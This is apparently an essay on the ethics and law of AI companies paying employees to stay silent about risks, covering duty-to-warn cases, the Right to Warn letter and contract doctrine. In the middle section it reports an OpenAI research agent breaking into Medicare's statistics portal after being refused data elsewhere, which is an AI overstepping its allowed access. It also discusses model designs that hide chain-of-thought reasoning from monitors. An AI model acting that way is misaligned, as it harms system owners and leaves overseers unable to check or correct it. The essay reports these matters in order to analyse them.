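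The duty in *Tarasoff* doesn't extend easily to the whole public. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had said that if the county released him he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, but not which child. The county released him into his mother's custody without warning anyone, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy who lived nearby. The same court found that the county had no duty to warn the neighbours, partly because it thought such general warnings would do little good. People who might suffer from an AI accident are usually in the position of those neighbours. But the ruling that the county didn't have to warn them doesn't imply that it could have paid for the silence of a probation officer who wanted to.

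British Columbia's suit against OpenAI is closer to *Tarasoff*. Khaleej Times also reported that the suit alleges the company failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by the person who later carried out a mass school shooting. In both cases, the danger came from somebody whose privacy also mattered. When a researcher is worried about her employer's model, the company that wants secrecy is also the source of the danger, so its claim to her silence should be weaker than a patient's claim to a therapist's silence.

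### Why the weaker claim is enough

A contract of silence makes a difference only when someone might otherwise have talked. To object to such a contract, the public therefore needs only a right that the company not obstruct people who would have given a warning, not a right to hear from the company itself.

It seems that you can have a complaint about not getting information even if nobody owes it to you. A passer-by may have no duty to tell you that the bridge ahead is down, but you would still have a serious complaint against the bridge's owner if he paid people not to mention it.

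The word "willing" raises a difficulty, because a person who has taken money for her silence may no longer want to speak, and then it is unclear whom the company is stopping. OpenAI's case is fairly easy, because it asked people to choose between their own pay and their freedom to criticise, and someone who signs to keep her savings may be as willing to speak as before. The case is harder when someone sells her silence for a few million dollars, because she has at least partly changed her mind. But the company paid to change it, and the public can object to that for the same reason you can object to the owner of the bridge.

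The strong claim may still be right in some cases, such as when a company knows that its model has broken into somebody's computers. Officials have begun to make both claims together. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter in which state attorneys general asked OpenAI to be transparent about a security breach and to protect its employees from retaliation.

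### The Right to Warn letter

Two years earlier, current and former AI company employees had argued for the weaker claim in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It appeared on 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after Vox revealed OpenAI's exit terms. Eleven of its 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo and Saunders signed by name. Six people signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The well-known AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

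The signatories argue that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that outsiders don't, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. In 2024 the companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments, and none to share it with the public. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable". But confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising their concerns with anyone except the companies. The signatories add that ordinary whistleblower law mostly covers illegal acts, and that creating many of the risks that worry them is not yet illegal.

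They ask AI companies to commit to four principles. A company would:

- neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, nor punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or similar benefits
- provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- support open criticism and allow staff to raise concerns with the public too, so long as they appropriately protect trade secrets and other intellectual property
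- not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

The signatories mostly ask companies to stop obstructing warnings. Only the anonymous process would require companies to set up something new, and the signatories never demand that a company publish what it knows.

Saunders treats trade secrets as only one part of a company's confidential information, so protecting them still leaves employees free to share the rest. He uses "trade secret" to mean information about how a system works that would help a competitor copy it. Confidential information is anything about the company that isn't public, including internal discussions and details of safety systems that give it no competitive advantage. An employee could report that her company had skipped a safety test, for example, without helping anyone build its model.

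The last principle is the most contentious. The signatories accept that employees should first try an adequate anonymous process once one exists, but want employees to remain free to go to the public until then. This leaves the employee to decide whether a process is adequate and whether it has failed, and she may have seen only part of the evidence or have a grudge. A company has some reason to resist a principle that lets its least careful employee make those decisions.

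### Who knew about the Medicare breach?

An incident in Australia shows how much outsiders can depend on people inside an AI company. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked one of its internal AI agents to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public data, including parts of internal program files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

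OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there did not deal with the message for almost 36 hours.

Jason Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, whose name was on the company's 2024 exit letter, went to Sydney to answer a parliamentary inquiry's questions about the delay. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first and should have informed those affected much sooner. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

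No silence clause is known to have played a part in this. But for at least 29 days, people at OpenAI knew about a hole in a government system that the government didn't know about. If the company had decided never to send the email, an employee might have been the only other person who could warn the government. The case also shows the limits of relying on employees. For almost eight weeks before OpenAI's record of the incident, it seems no one there had noticed the breach, so even staff who were completely free to talk would have had nothing to report.

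The public also gets such news from outsiders. According to Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI did, and outside investigators uncovered at least one other incident. Hugging Face and the investigators could find traces of an attack on computers outside the company. They would be much less likely to find out if OpenAI had ignored a bad test result.

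### What can stay secret?

If an OpenAI employee had learned of the Medicare breach in August and posted the details online, she would have told hackers how to get in before anyone had closed the hole. The staff of Services Australia had a claim to those details, but everyone else could wait until they had fixed the hole. Similarly, right-to-know law lets local officials learn where on its site a business keeps a hazardous chemical, but the business can ask them not to tell the public the exact location.

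Some technical knowledge stays dangerous for longer. In his 2011 paper "Information Hazards," the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. If a model can give useful advice on making a virus more lethal, the public has an interest in knowing that it can, and a strong interest in the advice itself not being published. An employee can usually warn people about the capability without revealing the advice.

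Companies can also keep many trade secrets while the public learns of the risks. The baker's assistant can say that the cake contains almonds without revealing how the baker makes it. Under the 1986 chemicals law, a company that claims a trade secret may withhold the exact name of a chemical, but it has to justify the claim and disclose the general type of chemical. A doctor who needs the name to treat a patient can still get it. This seems a sensible model for AI, because it lets a company protect its invention without letting it call every embarrassing fact a trade secret.

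Privacy protects users, who may have told ChatGPT about an illness or a divorce, as well as colleagues. An employee can usually warn the public without naming any of them. If a particular person poses the danger, as in *Tarasoff*, the employee may have to name that person, but should normally do so to the police or the person at risk rather than to a newspaper.

Frank internal discussion is harder to protect without protecting too much. Engineers have to be able to write "I think this is unsafe" without expecting to read it in a newspaper. Otherwise they may stop writing it, much as Justice Clark feared patients would stop speaking openly. An employee shouldn't publish a colleague's half-formed worry merely because it sounds alarming. But the same discussion may show that managers heard a serious warning and went ahead anyway, which is often what outsiders most need to know. The employee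 could describe the warning and the decision without publishing the whole conversation or naming the junior people in it.

None of these reasons supports a non-disparagement clause like OpenAI's, which also covered criticism that revealed nothing confidential.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The limits are hardest to apply when the secret is nearly the same thing as the danger. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Many current models write out their reasoning as they work, and people can read it for signs of trouble. According to a longer Journal investigation, which the Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the three researchers worried that new designs would make models more capable while showing less of this reasoning.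 Balesni helped write a proposal that AI companies agree not to pursue designs that hide it.

On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique of this kind. OpenAI began looking for a leak. Its investigators suspected that the three had given information about model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Greenblatt had been helping METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's agreement. He denies passing any confidential information to The Information.

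OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Its research leaders described a serious breach of trust, beyond what the researchers had described, in a 9 October statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, generally kept employment matters private, and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. Their account has some support, because staff had been openly criticising the company for weeks. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes a 10 September post in which Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%, and a post from the next day in which Korbak said he was very happy to be allowed to criticise OpenAI.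 Maria Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. According to the Journal, Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. Korbak says OpenAI had assigned him to work with METR and then dismissed him for using unapproved channels, including disappearing messages on the app Signal, which he calls basic security practice. Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI told the Journal that the access itself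 wasn't the problem and that Signal wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thought three different explanations in three simultaneous meetings looked like a pretext. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams. Turner, Scorah and Koch objected that OpenAI had promised to share information with outside evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for allegedly doing so.

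If OpenAI's account is right, the public has little to complain about in the dismissals themselves. The design of a new model is a clear example of a trade secret, and the Right to Warn signatories accepted that staff should protect trade secrets. Anthropic, which has agreed to give METR's staff access much like that of its own employees, also withholds model designs. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished them for doing the job it had given them, and made its remaining staff less likely to warn anyone. Or the rules may have been unclear, and OpenAI may have honestly believed the researchers had broken them. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information it thinks the three mishandled. It may have fair reasons for not saying, including their privacy.

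The public has a claim to know that Astra's reasoning may be harder to monitor, but not to know the model's full design. According to Turner, Scorah and Koch, OpenAI's own technical paper acknowledged the monitoring problem. If an employee can't support such a warning without describing the secret technique, she could take it to an outside evaluator that has promised to keep the technique confidential but is free to publish its conclusions. This would serve the public and the company better than a leak to a newspaper, but it works only if staff know what they may tell the evaluator. Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations at all.

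## Is paying someone not to warn worse than failing to warn?

If companies must not obstruct people who are willing to warn the public, we need to know what counts as obstruction. Suppose an AI company sells hospitals a program that checks prescriptions. One of its engineers discovers that the program sometimes misses lethal drug combinations, and her managers know too. They could say nothing to the hospitals and leave her alone. If she was about to phone the hospitals, they could ask her not to. They could pay her $2 million to promise never to mention the flaw, or threaten to cancel shares she has already earned if she mentions it.

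Managers who say nothing and leave the engineer alone have failed to warn the hospitals. That is probably wrong, because their company sold the program, but they haven't stopped her from giving a warning. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005), an essay about ending medical treatment, proposes a useful test. You let something happen, rather than cause it, if it would still have happened had you made no decision. If the managers had all been on holiday, the hospitals would still have heard nothing from them. But if the engineer drops her phone call because a manager asked her to, then by this test his request caused harm, however polite it was, because the patients would have been saved if he had been on holiday.

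That seems too quick, because requests work in different ways. The manager may tell her, truthfully, that a colleague is switching the program off tonight. He has then given her a good reason to think the call is unnecessary, and she can judge it for herself. If he only says that he would rather she didn't call, she can refuse, or agree and change her mind tomorrow. (A request from someone who controls her next promotion may of course be a threat put politely.)

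The $2 million is different because it gives her a reason to keep quiet that has nothing to do with whether the patients are in danger. She also can't simply take back her promise, because the company can try to hold her to it if she changes her mind. The threat to her shares has the same two features. So when the company pays her to keep quiet instead of just asking, it seems to go from withholding help to preventing it.

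### The tort of preventing help

American law draws a similar line for physical rescues. It generally lets you ignore a stranger in danger, even when helping would be easy. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* acknowledges older decisions under which a man may "sit on the dock, smoke his cigar, and watch the other drown". But under section 326, someone who "intentionally prevents a third person from giving to another aid" needed to avoid physical harm is liable for the resulting physical harm. Section 327 extends this to people who negligently prevent the aid.

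In *Riggs v. Colis* (1985), the Idaho Court of Appeals considered a claim under both sections. A man in a tavern had pushed David Riggs to the floor and was slashing him with a knife. Riggs's friend Danny Knapp moved to help, but John Colis pointed a second knife at Knapp and said, "Don't move." Riggs sued Colis, who said he had drawn the knife in self-defence. The court thought a jury could reasonably disbelieve him and sent the case back. It explained that such a claim needs a victim, a rescuer and someone whose interference actually prevented the rescuer from giving aid.

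In the California Court of Appeal case *Soldano v. O'Daniels* (1983), a customer from Happy Jack's Saloon ran to a bar across the street, told an employee that someone had threatened a man at the saloon, and asked the employee to call the police or let him use the phone. The employee used no force, but he allegedly refused both requests, and the threatened man was shot dead. The court decided that the employee had a duty to make the call or let the customer make it. It stressed that nobody had to go to the victim's aid, but that a citizen in these circumstances had a duty "not to impede another who has chosen to summon aid".

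This distinction also appears in the New York Appellate Division's *Barnes v. Dungan* (1999), which contrasts failing to provide medical help with stopping a willing colleague from giving CPR, though the judges noted that no New York court had directly addressed the issue. Criminal law has a rough parallel in the federal offence of "misprision of felony". Stanford Law School's *Turning Bystanders into Upstanders Amid Sexual Crimes* (2018) explains that the offence requires someone to conceal a known felony, not merely fail to report it.

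The engineer's patients would have some trouble using section 326. They would meet its requirement of physical harm, since the flaw could kill them, though someone whose bank details leaked because of a silenced warning would not. But a court might hesitate to say that the company "prevented" the engineer from speaking, because she accepted $2 million and could still warn them, whereas Knapp had not agreed to stand still. The threat to take her shares is much closer to what Colis did, although losing savings is less serious than being stabbed.

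Section 326 does not mention imminent danger, but the duty in *Soldano* depends on it. According to LexPlug's summary of *Stangle v. Fireman's Fund Insurance*, a later California court refused to make a business lend its phone to someone reporting a theft, because nobody was in imminent danger of physical harm. Many warnings about AI concern harms that are years away, if they come at all. The tort therefore gives good support to the principle that people who don't have to help may still have to avoid obstructing someone who is trying to, but most members of the public would probably not win a lawsuit over a contract of silence.

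### Is preventing help worse than not helping?

The philosopher Matthew Hanser treats preventing people from being saved as separate from both killing them and letting them die. If a car is rolling towards a cliff and someone moves a rock that would have stopped it, Hanser thinks they harm the driver and violate the driver's right against interference, even though they didn't push the car. Yet he also thinks that, other things being equal, preventing a rescue is no worse than letting someone die.

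James Rachels went further and denied that killing is in itself worse than letting die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses his pair of cases. In one, a man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. In the other, a man who had planned to do the same finds the boy already drowning and watches. The two men seem equally bad. If Hanser or Rachels is right, a company that pays its engineer to keep quiet may be no worse than one that knows just as much and never tells the hospitals.

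But on Hanser's account, letting someone die violates a right to help, and people don't always have that right. A rival company that noticed the flaw might have no duty to announce it. Yet if the rival paid the engineer to keep quiet, hoping for a scandal that would ruin its competitor, it would surely wrong the patients. Buying silence isn't always worse than keeping silent, since a company that hides a lethal flaw does something far worse than one that pays an employee not to mention a trivial one. Buying silence differs in that it can be wrong even when the buyer had no duty to speak. A company that buys silence has usually also chosen to say nothing itself, so outsiders hear from neither the company nor the employee.

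Jeff McMahan, in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), pays more attention to who provides the help. Suppose you are keeping a sick man alive by letting doctors connect him to your body. McMahan thinks you let him die if you disconnect yourself, but an outsider who disconnects you without your permission kills him. A doctor who does it at your request may only be letting him die, because the doctor acts on your behalf. McMahan includes help that has not yet begun to work, so his account could cover a warning the engineer is about to give.

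On this account, an engineer who decides not to phone is withdrawing her own help. A company that frightens her out of phoning looks like the outsider, since giving in to a threat isn't giving permission. A company that pays her does have her permission, so it looks more like the doctor, though the likeness isn't very close. The doctor carries out your decision, whereas the company bought hers because the warning would have cost it money. Her permission may not last either, and if she later decides to warn the hospitals, a company that goes to court to stop her can hardly claim to be acting on her behalf. OpenAI's release allowed for this by letting the company seek a court order against a former employee who spoke.

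*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* objects that McMahan lets his moral views affect how he classifies acts. Removing the tube is the same act whoever does it, but he calls it "letting die" when you remove it yourself because he already thinks you are allowed to. The objection seems fair, and it counts against an easy defence of contracts of silence. A company can't argue that it merely let the harm happen because the employee was entitled to sell her silence, and then conclude that it was allowed to buy it.

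### How a warning differs from a rescue

Knapp was a few steps from his friend, but a warning helps patients only if the engineer decides to speak, the hospitals believe her, and somebody fixes or switches off the program in time. Hanser counts someone as prevented from being saved only if the rescue was really on its way. A court would likewise want proof that the interference made the difference, and a patient's family could rarely supply it.

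This makes the wrong harder to prove, but doesn't make it small. Suppose the flaw will kill ten patients unless the hospitals act in time. If there is a one in two chance that the engineer would have spoken without the contract, and a one in five chance that the hospitals would then have acted in time, a contract that is certain to silence her leads to one more death on average (10 × 1/2 × 1/5), though nobody will ever know which patient would have lived. With a vaguer worry about future AI systems, all of these numbers are guesses, and the chance that anyone would act in time may be close to zero.

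The danger may also be in dispute. A paramedic can stop a bystander from dragging a crash victim out of a car, because moving the victim might paralyse him. Similarly, a company may honestly believe that its engineer has misread the data and that her warning will lead hospitals to abandon a program that saves lives. That would justify arguing with her, showing her the data, or publishing a reply. Paying her to stay quiet is a poor way to correct a mistake, because it works just as well if she is right. The company is also a less trustworthy judge than the paramedic, who has nothing to gain from leaving the victim in the car.

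Lastly, the warner agreed to stop. She can't waive the patients' complaint for them, so her agreement matters to them mostly as evidence. If she took a modest sum without hesitating, perhaps she wasn't very worried or wouldn't have phoned anyway.

### Offers and threats, seen from outside

For the engineer, an offer is very different from a threat. If she turns down $2 million, she is no worse off than before, but if she defies the threat, she loses pay she has already earned. The difference doesn't matter to a patient on the wrong combination of drugs, who goes unwarned either way. That someone was paid well to stay silent doesn't seem to give him less to complain about.

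The law has mostly considered bought silence from the position of the two people making the deal. Kazez (2018), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and the Ethics of Paying for Silence*, points out that an accused person can usually buy an accuser's silence legally, but an accuser who demands money for it may be committing blackmail. If the engineer had told her managers "pay me or I'll phone the hospitals", she might have committed a crime against the company, yet the patients would be no worse off than if the company had offered to pay her first. *Blackmail and the Wrongful Non-Disclosure Agreement* suggests that linking such agreements to the criminal law of blackmail would let society recognise that some of them are blameworthy too.

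Outsiders should still care about some differences between paying for silence and threatening to cancel vested equity. A company that pays new money for silence has to pay each person, so it has some reason to save its money for people who know something damaging. Threatening to cancel vested equity costs almost nothing, so a company can do it to everyone who leaves. OpenAI routinely asked departing employees to sign, and its terms could silence a person with a serious warning along with dozens who had nothing to report. A large payment to one engineer shortly after she finds a flaw also suggests that the company knows what it is hiding, which a clause in standard exit papers does not.

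These differences concern how many warnings the company stops and what it knows, and neither depends on whether it used money or fear. A company could make a targeted threat, or offer a small bonus to every departing employee. The only additional wrong in a threat is the one it does to the employee.

### Who does the wronging?

The company is the main wrongdoer in the engineer's case. It wants the silence, wrote the promise, and can get the same promise from every other engineer who has seen the flaw. But she signed it, and if she hadn't, the patients might have heard about the flaw.

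In *Selling Silence*, the legal scholar Scott Altman argues that people who accept money not to reveal that someone sexually harassed them can share in the wrong. Drawing on a prominent theory of complicity, he says they are complicit if they agree to cooperate with the wrongdoer's plan, seek to benefit from cooperating, and should have anticipated the plan's purpose. They may be complicit even if they hope the plan fails. Someone who keeps quiet without a deal may know that her silence helps the harasser, but she has not agreed to anything or taken anything for it.

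Altman loosely compares victims who sign to a bank clerk who gives robbers the vault combination under threat. He doesn't mean to condemn them. Most are under less pressure than the clerk, but having few choices and needing the money make what they do less wrong, and he thinks the harasser does far greater wrong. In some settlements the pressure may be greater. Temple Law School's *When Silence Isn’t a Choice* argues that an agreement to give up one's voice for money can amount to coercion when one side has much more power and the other has few options.

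By these standards, most people who signed OpenAI's exit papers to keep their equity probably deserve little blame. Many presumably knew of no particular danger, so it is hard to say they should have foreseen what their silence would hide. None of this reduces OpenAI's blame. If a robber forces a clerk to open the vault, her excuse doesn't make him less to blame, and his threat is another wrong.

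People other than the two parties can also share responsibility. In *Plaintiffs' Lawyers' Disclosure Duties*, Gilat Juli Bachar (2026) argues that lawyers who negotiate settlements for injured clients often help conceal risks to public health and safety, and challenges the assumption that these lawyers needn't consider outsiders at all.

Now suppose that the engineer is rich, has two other job offers, and knows that the program will kill people. The company offers her $5 million to stay silent, and she signs after thinking about it for a month. Her silence is hard to excuse. As *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* notes, almost everyone believes that we must rescue people from serious danger when we can do so with little sacrifice. The $5 million she would have lost by speaking doesn't seem to excuse her. If someone offered you a fortune to leave a child to drown in a pond, the money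 wouldn't excuse you for accepting.

The engineer has a better defence in the same work, which traces the duty of rescue to a direct physical encounter between rescuer and victim, because she has never met the patients. If she has a duty to them, it must come from something else, perhaps from having built the program or from knowing what they can't find out. Starting from *Tarasoff*, Bachar (2024) argues that "informed bystanders" can owe people a duty to warn them, and names expertise among the criteria that courts already seem to consider. The engineer fits that description well, since she knows of a specific, deadly flaw and the patients depend on someone like her to notice it. She and the company both wrong the patients, and neither can use the other's part as an excuse.

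This would be much harder to say of a well-paid researcher who has a general feeling that her company is moving too fast and signs away the right to criticise it. She may have no duty to tell anyone, in which case any wrong to the public is the company's alone.

### Selling what she could keep for nothing

One might object that if the researcher in this last case may keep quiet for nothing, she may also keep quiet for money, since the public hears just as much either way. Kimberly Ferzan argues in *NDAs* (2023) that anyone who would ban such agreements to protect third parties may be presupposing that the signer had a duty to rescue them. The law has not settled the matter either. In *Promises of Silence* (1998), Garfield quotes the contract scholar M. P. Furmston on the unresolved question of how far "one can sell one's silence", and adds that American courts had hardly explored it.

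Altman replies that a promise of silence also covers the future. A person who has no duty to speak today may have one in five years, when speaking would be less of a burden on her. He thinks the state shouldn't help people bind themselves to violate such a duty. This applies even more strongly to AI researchers, because what they know can also become more important. A researcher may leave a company vaguely uneasy, sign a promise with no end date, and realise after an accident elsewhere that she knows what caused it.

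He adds that some people who never have a duty to speak will later want to, and that courts shouldn't enforce a promise whose central aim is to stop someone from serving the public good. The word "central" exempts ordinary full-time jobs, which stop people from doing some good deeds but aren't taken for that purpose. A non-disparagement clause with no exception for safety is harder to defend, though a company could say that the clause's central aim was to prevent spiteful gossip.

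Both replies are about whether a court should enforce the promise, and a critic could accept them while insisting that there was nothing wrong with making the deal. A better reply is that the objection shows at most that the employee does nothing wrong by selling her silence, which leaves open whether the company does wrong by buying it. The customer from Happy Jack's had no legal duty to call the police, and nobody could have sued him for staying on his bar stool, but that didn't entitle the employee across the street to keep him from the phone. Similarly, the public's complaint against a company that buys silence depends only on the company's duty not to stop the employee from speaking, whether or not she had a duty to speak.

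A defender of the company might answer that the customer wanted to call and the researcher wanted the money. But people who are free to do something for nothing aren't always free to do it for money. You may stay at home on election day, yet American federal law forbids anyone to pay you to withhold your vote. We leave the choice to you because it is your vote, and we don't want candidates buying abstentions from people who would have opposed them. We let employees keep quiet for a different reason: speaking can end their careers, and we don't demand that much of people. That is a good reason not to force them to speak, but it doesn't entitle the company that the warning would have embarrassed to buy their silence.

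People sell other freedoms without wronging anyone. A neighbour can pay you to stop practising the trumpet, because your stopping puts nobody in danger. So the reply applies only to contracts that cover serious risks to others, and only if the employee might otherwise have given a warning. If the researcher would never have spoken, the company prevented no warning, although it may not have known that when it paid her.

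## When do courts refuse to enforce silence for the public's sake?

Suppose the engineer takes the $2 million, changes her mind a year later and phones the hospitals, and the company sues her for breaking her promise. She can't easily claim that the company forced her to sign, but she can argue that no court should enforce a promise like hers. Lawyers call this the public policy defence. It allows a court to refuse to enforce a contract if doing so would damage an important public interest, even if both sides agreed freely. In a standard textbook example, no judge will make a client pay a hit man who sues for his fee after doing the job.

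Contracts that require silence are harder to judge than contracts for murder, because many of them are harmless or useful. A court needs a way to distinguish the baker's promise to keep his rye bread recipe secret from his promise to keep quiet about the almonds.

### The balancing test

American courts usually work from section 178 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), the American Law Institute's summary of contract law. Under that section, a promise is unenforceable if legislation makes it so, or if a public policy against enforcing it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. Because the policy must clearly outweigh that interest, the company wins if the two are about equal.

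In favour of enforcement, the court considers:

- what the parties justifiably expected
- what anyone would forfeit if the court refused
- any special public interest in enforcing that particular term

Against enforcement, it considers:

- how strong the opposing policy is, judging by legislation and earlier decisions
- how likely a refusal is to further that policy
- how serious any misconduct was, and how deliberate
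- how directly the misconduct is connected with the term

Most of these favor the engineer. Her managers deliberately hid a lethal flaw and used her promise to hide it. She has already phoned, so a court's refusal to enforce the promise can't prompt this warning, but it would let the next engineer know that she can speak. The company can reply that it expected silence in return for its $2 million and would now lose the money.

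She also has to say which public policy the promise offends. Under Section 179, that policy can come from relevant legislation or from the court's own view of what the public welfare requires. The section gives examples, such as the long-standing policy against contracts that restrain trade, but the list isn't meant to be complete.

This leaves judges a lot of discretion. Hoffman and Lampmann, in *Hushing Contracts* (2019), call the Restatement "singularly vague and unhelpful" on confidentiality. They suggest that it is vague because its drafters worked in the 1960s and 1970s, and companies rarely used confidentiality clauses until the mid-1980s.

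### Trade secrets and concealed crimes

Garfield proposes a more definite version of the test for contracts of silence. A court would refuse to enforce the contract if the public's interest in hearing the information clearly outweighs the interest in keeping it confidential. To keep judges from simply relying on their own opinions, he asks them to look at other areas of law where legislators or courts have already weighed the same two interests. The parties' agreement doesn't help judges weigh them, because the parties had no reason to consider the public when they made it.

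He starts with the two easiest cases. The first is an employee's promise not to reveal a trade secret, which a court should normally enforce because it only adds to a protection that lawmakers have already chosen to give. Even without the promise, an employee who gives away her employer's trade secret breaches her duty of loyalty and can be liable in tort. Courts can also shield trade secrets when parties to a lawsuit exchange evidence, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts them from what the government has to publish.

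But it has to stay within that protection. Courts often refuse to enforce a promise to keep secret everything an employee learned at work, because it could prevent her from working for anyone else in the industry. In 1989, an Illinois court refused to enforce an agreement that defined confidential information as essentially everything the company told an employee about its services. But the judges in such cases were protecting competition, and Garfield doubts that the precedents fit an employee who wants to warn the public and has no plans to compete.

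A contract to conceal a crime is at the other extreme. Most American states have an offence called "compounding", which the Model Penal Code, an influential draft criminal code, defines as accepting money in return for not reporting an offence to law enforcement. Someone who doesn't report a crime, or promises not to, commits this offence only if she takes payment for it, just as the law lets people stay away from the polls but not take money for doing so.

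Courts refuse to enforce contracts to conceal crimes from the police, whether the crimes are minor or serious. Whistleblower statutes and court decisions protecting employees fired for reporting crimes support this rule.

The Model Penal Code makes an exception for victims. A victim who agrees not to report a crime has a defence if she took no more than she believed the offender owed her for the harm. Its drafters also thought that courts should enforce the offender's promise to pay. Otherwise he could buy his way out of a prosecution and then refuse to hand over the money. (The first *Restatement of Contracts*, published in 1932, was stricter, and treated even a victim's promise of silence as illegal.)

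The rule against compounding concerns reports to law enforcement, which leaves an important gap for public warnings. It is much less clear whether a court would enforce a promise not to tell a newspaper about a crime, and Garfield leaves the question open.

### Between the extremes

Many dangerous secrets are neither trade secrets nor crimes. In one of Garfield's examples, a man carelessly breaks his neighbour's window and pays the only witness not to tell her. Tort law exists so that people like the neighbour can get compensation, and the contract is designed to prevent that. The man's only reason for wanting secrecy is to hide what he did, so a court should refuse to enforce the promise.

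Employers have good reason to want silence, since they could hardly run a business if they couldn't trust employees with sensitive information. But the law of agency, which governs an employee's duty of loyalty, lets her reveal a confidence to protect someone else's more important interest. Trade secret law doesn't help the employer much either. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court reasoned that if published data show that a pesticide has harmful side effects, sales may fall because the product is worth less to customers than they had thought, rather than because the company has lost an advantage over its competitors.

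A federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to a real contract in *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying Co.* (1972). An oil company hired a firm to survey its well and made the firm promise not to tell any third party the results. The survey showed that the company was taking oil from under the neighbouring property. The surveyors told the property's owners, and the oil company sued for breach of contract. The court refused to enforce the promise. It acknowledged that the company might not have committed a crime, since it might not have known it was taking the neighbours' oil, but the injury to them was the same either way.

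*Lachman* is probably the best precedent for someone in the engineer's position. A business bought silence that hid a harm to outsiders, and the court let the people who knew tell the victims. But the surveyors told only the owners, not the local paper.

A company could be free to dismiss an employee for talking and still have no right to sue her for it. The company might object that whistleblower statutes often protect only employees who report illegal conduct to a government agency, and usually don't protect those who go to the press. Garfield replies that those laws concern whether a company may stop employing someone it no longer trusts, and that making her pay damages or getting a court to order her silence is a more serious step.

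He suggests using tort law to judge non-disparagement clauses as well. A defamation claim succeeds only if the statement was false, which suggests a public policy in favour of truthful criticism. That policy might count against enforcing a promise not to criticise truthfully. This argument is weaker than the one about concealed crimes, because people constantly take on contractual duties that tort law doesn't impose, such as delivering a hundred pounds of cotton, and nobody thinks tort law forbids it.

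The hardest cases are those where the company has a good reason for secrecy and the public has a good reason to know. Product safety research is an example. Courts sometimes treat it as a trade secret because it can be expensive and a competitor could use it to get its own product approved. If the research shows that the product is dangerous, a judge has to weigh the two interests with little guidance from other law.

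Settlements with injured people are also difficult. A manufacturer may offer a customer more money if she promises not to discuss the defect that hurt her, and if her case is weak, that promise may be the most valuable thing she can offer. If courts refused to enforce it, she might get less or nothing. This is a reason to enforce promises made by victims, but it doesn't justify enforcing a promise when a company pays an uninjured employee to keep quiet about a danger to other people.

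### The cost to people outside the bargain

Hoffman and Lampmann justify the public policy defence differently. They think it should mainly limit a contract's externalities, which are the costs or benefits that fall on people outside the bargain. Factory smoke is an externality because the neighbours breathe it while the owners keep the profits, and contracts of silence can have externalities too. On this view, whether the two sides truly consented is no longer the central question. Hoffman and Lampmann are writing about agreements that hide sexual misconduct, but their argument would apply to other dangers too.

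Suppose silence about a defective product is worth $50 million to a firm, and an employee would accept $2 million for it. If they agree on $10 million, the firm gains $40 million and the employee gains $8 million. Any other price between $2 million and $50 million would split the same $48 million differently. But ten million customers each lose $50 because nobody warned them, a total of $500 million, so the contract produces a net loss of $452 million.

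In practice the customers can't outbid the firm, although together they would pay far more than $50 million for the warning. They don't know there is a warning to buy, and nobody would organise ten million people over $50 each.

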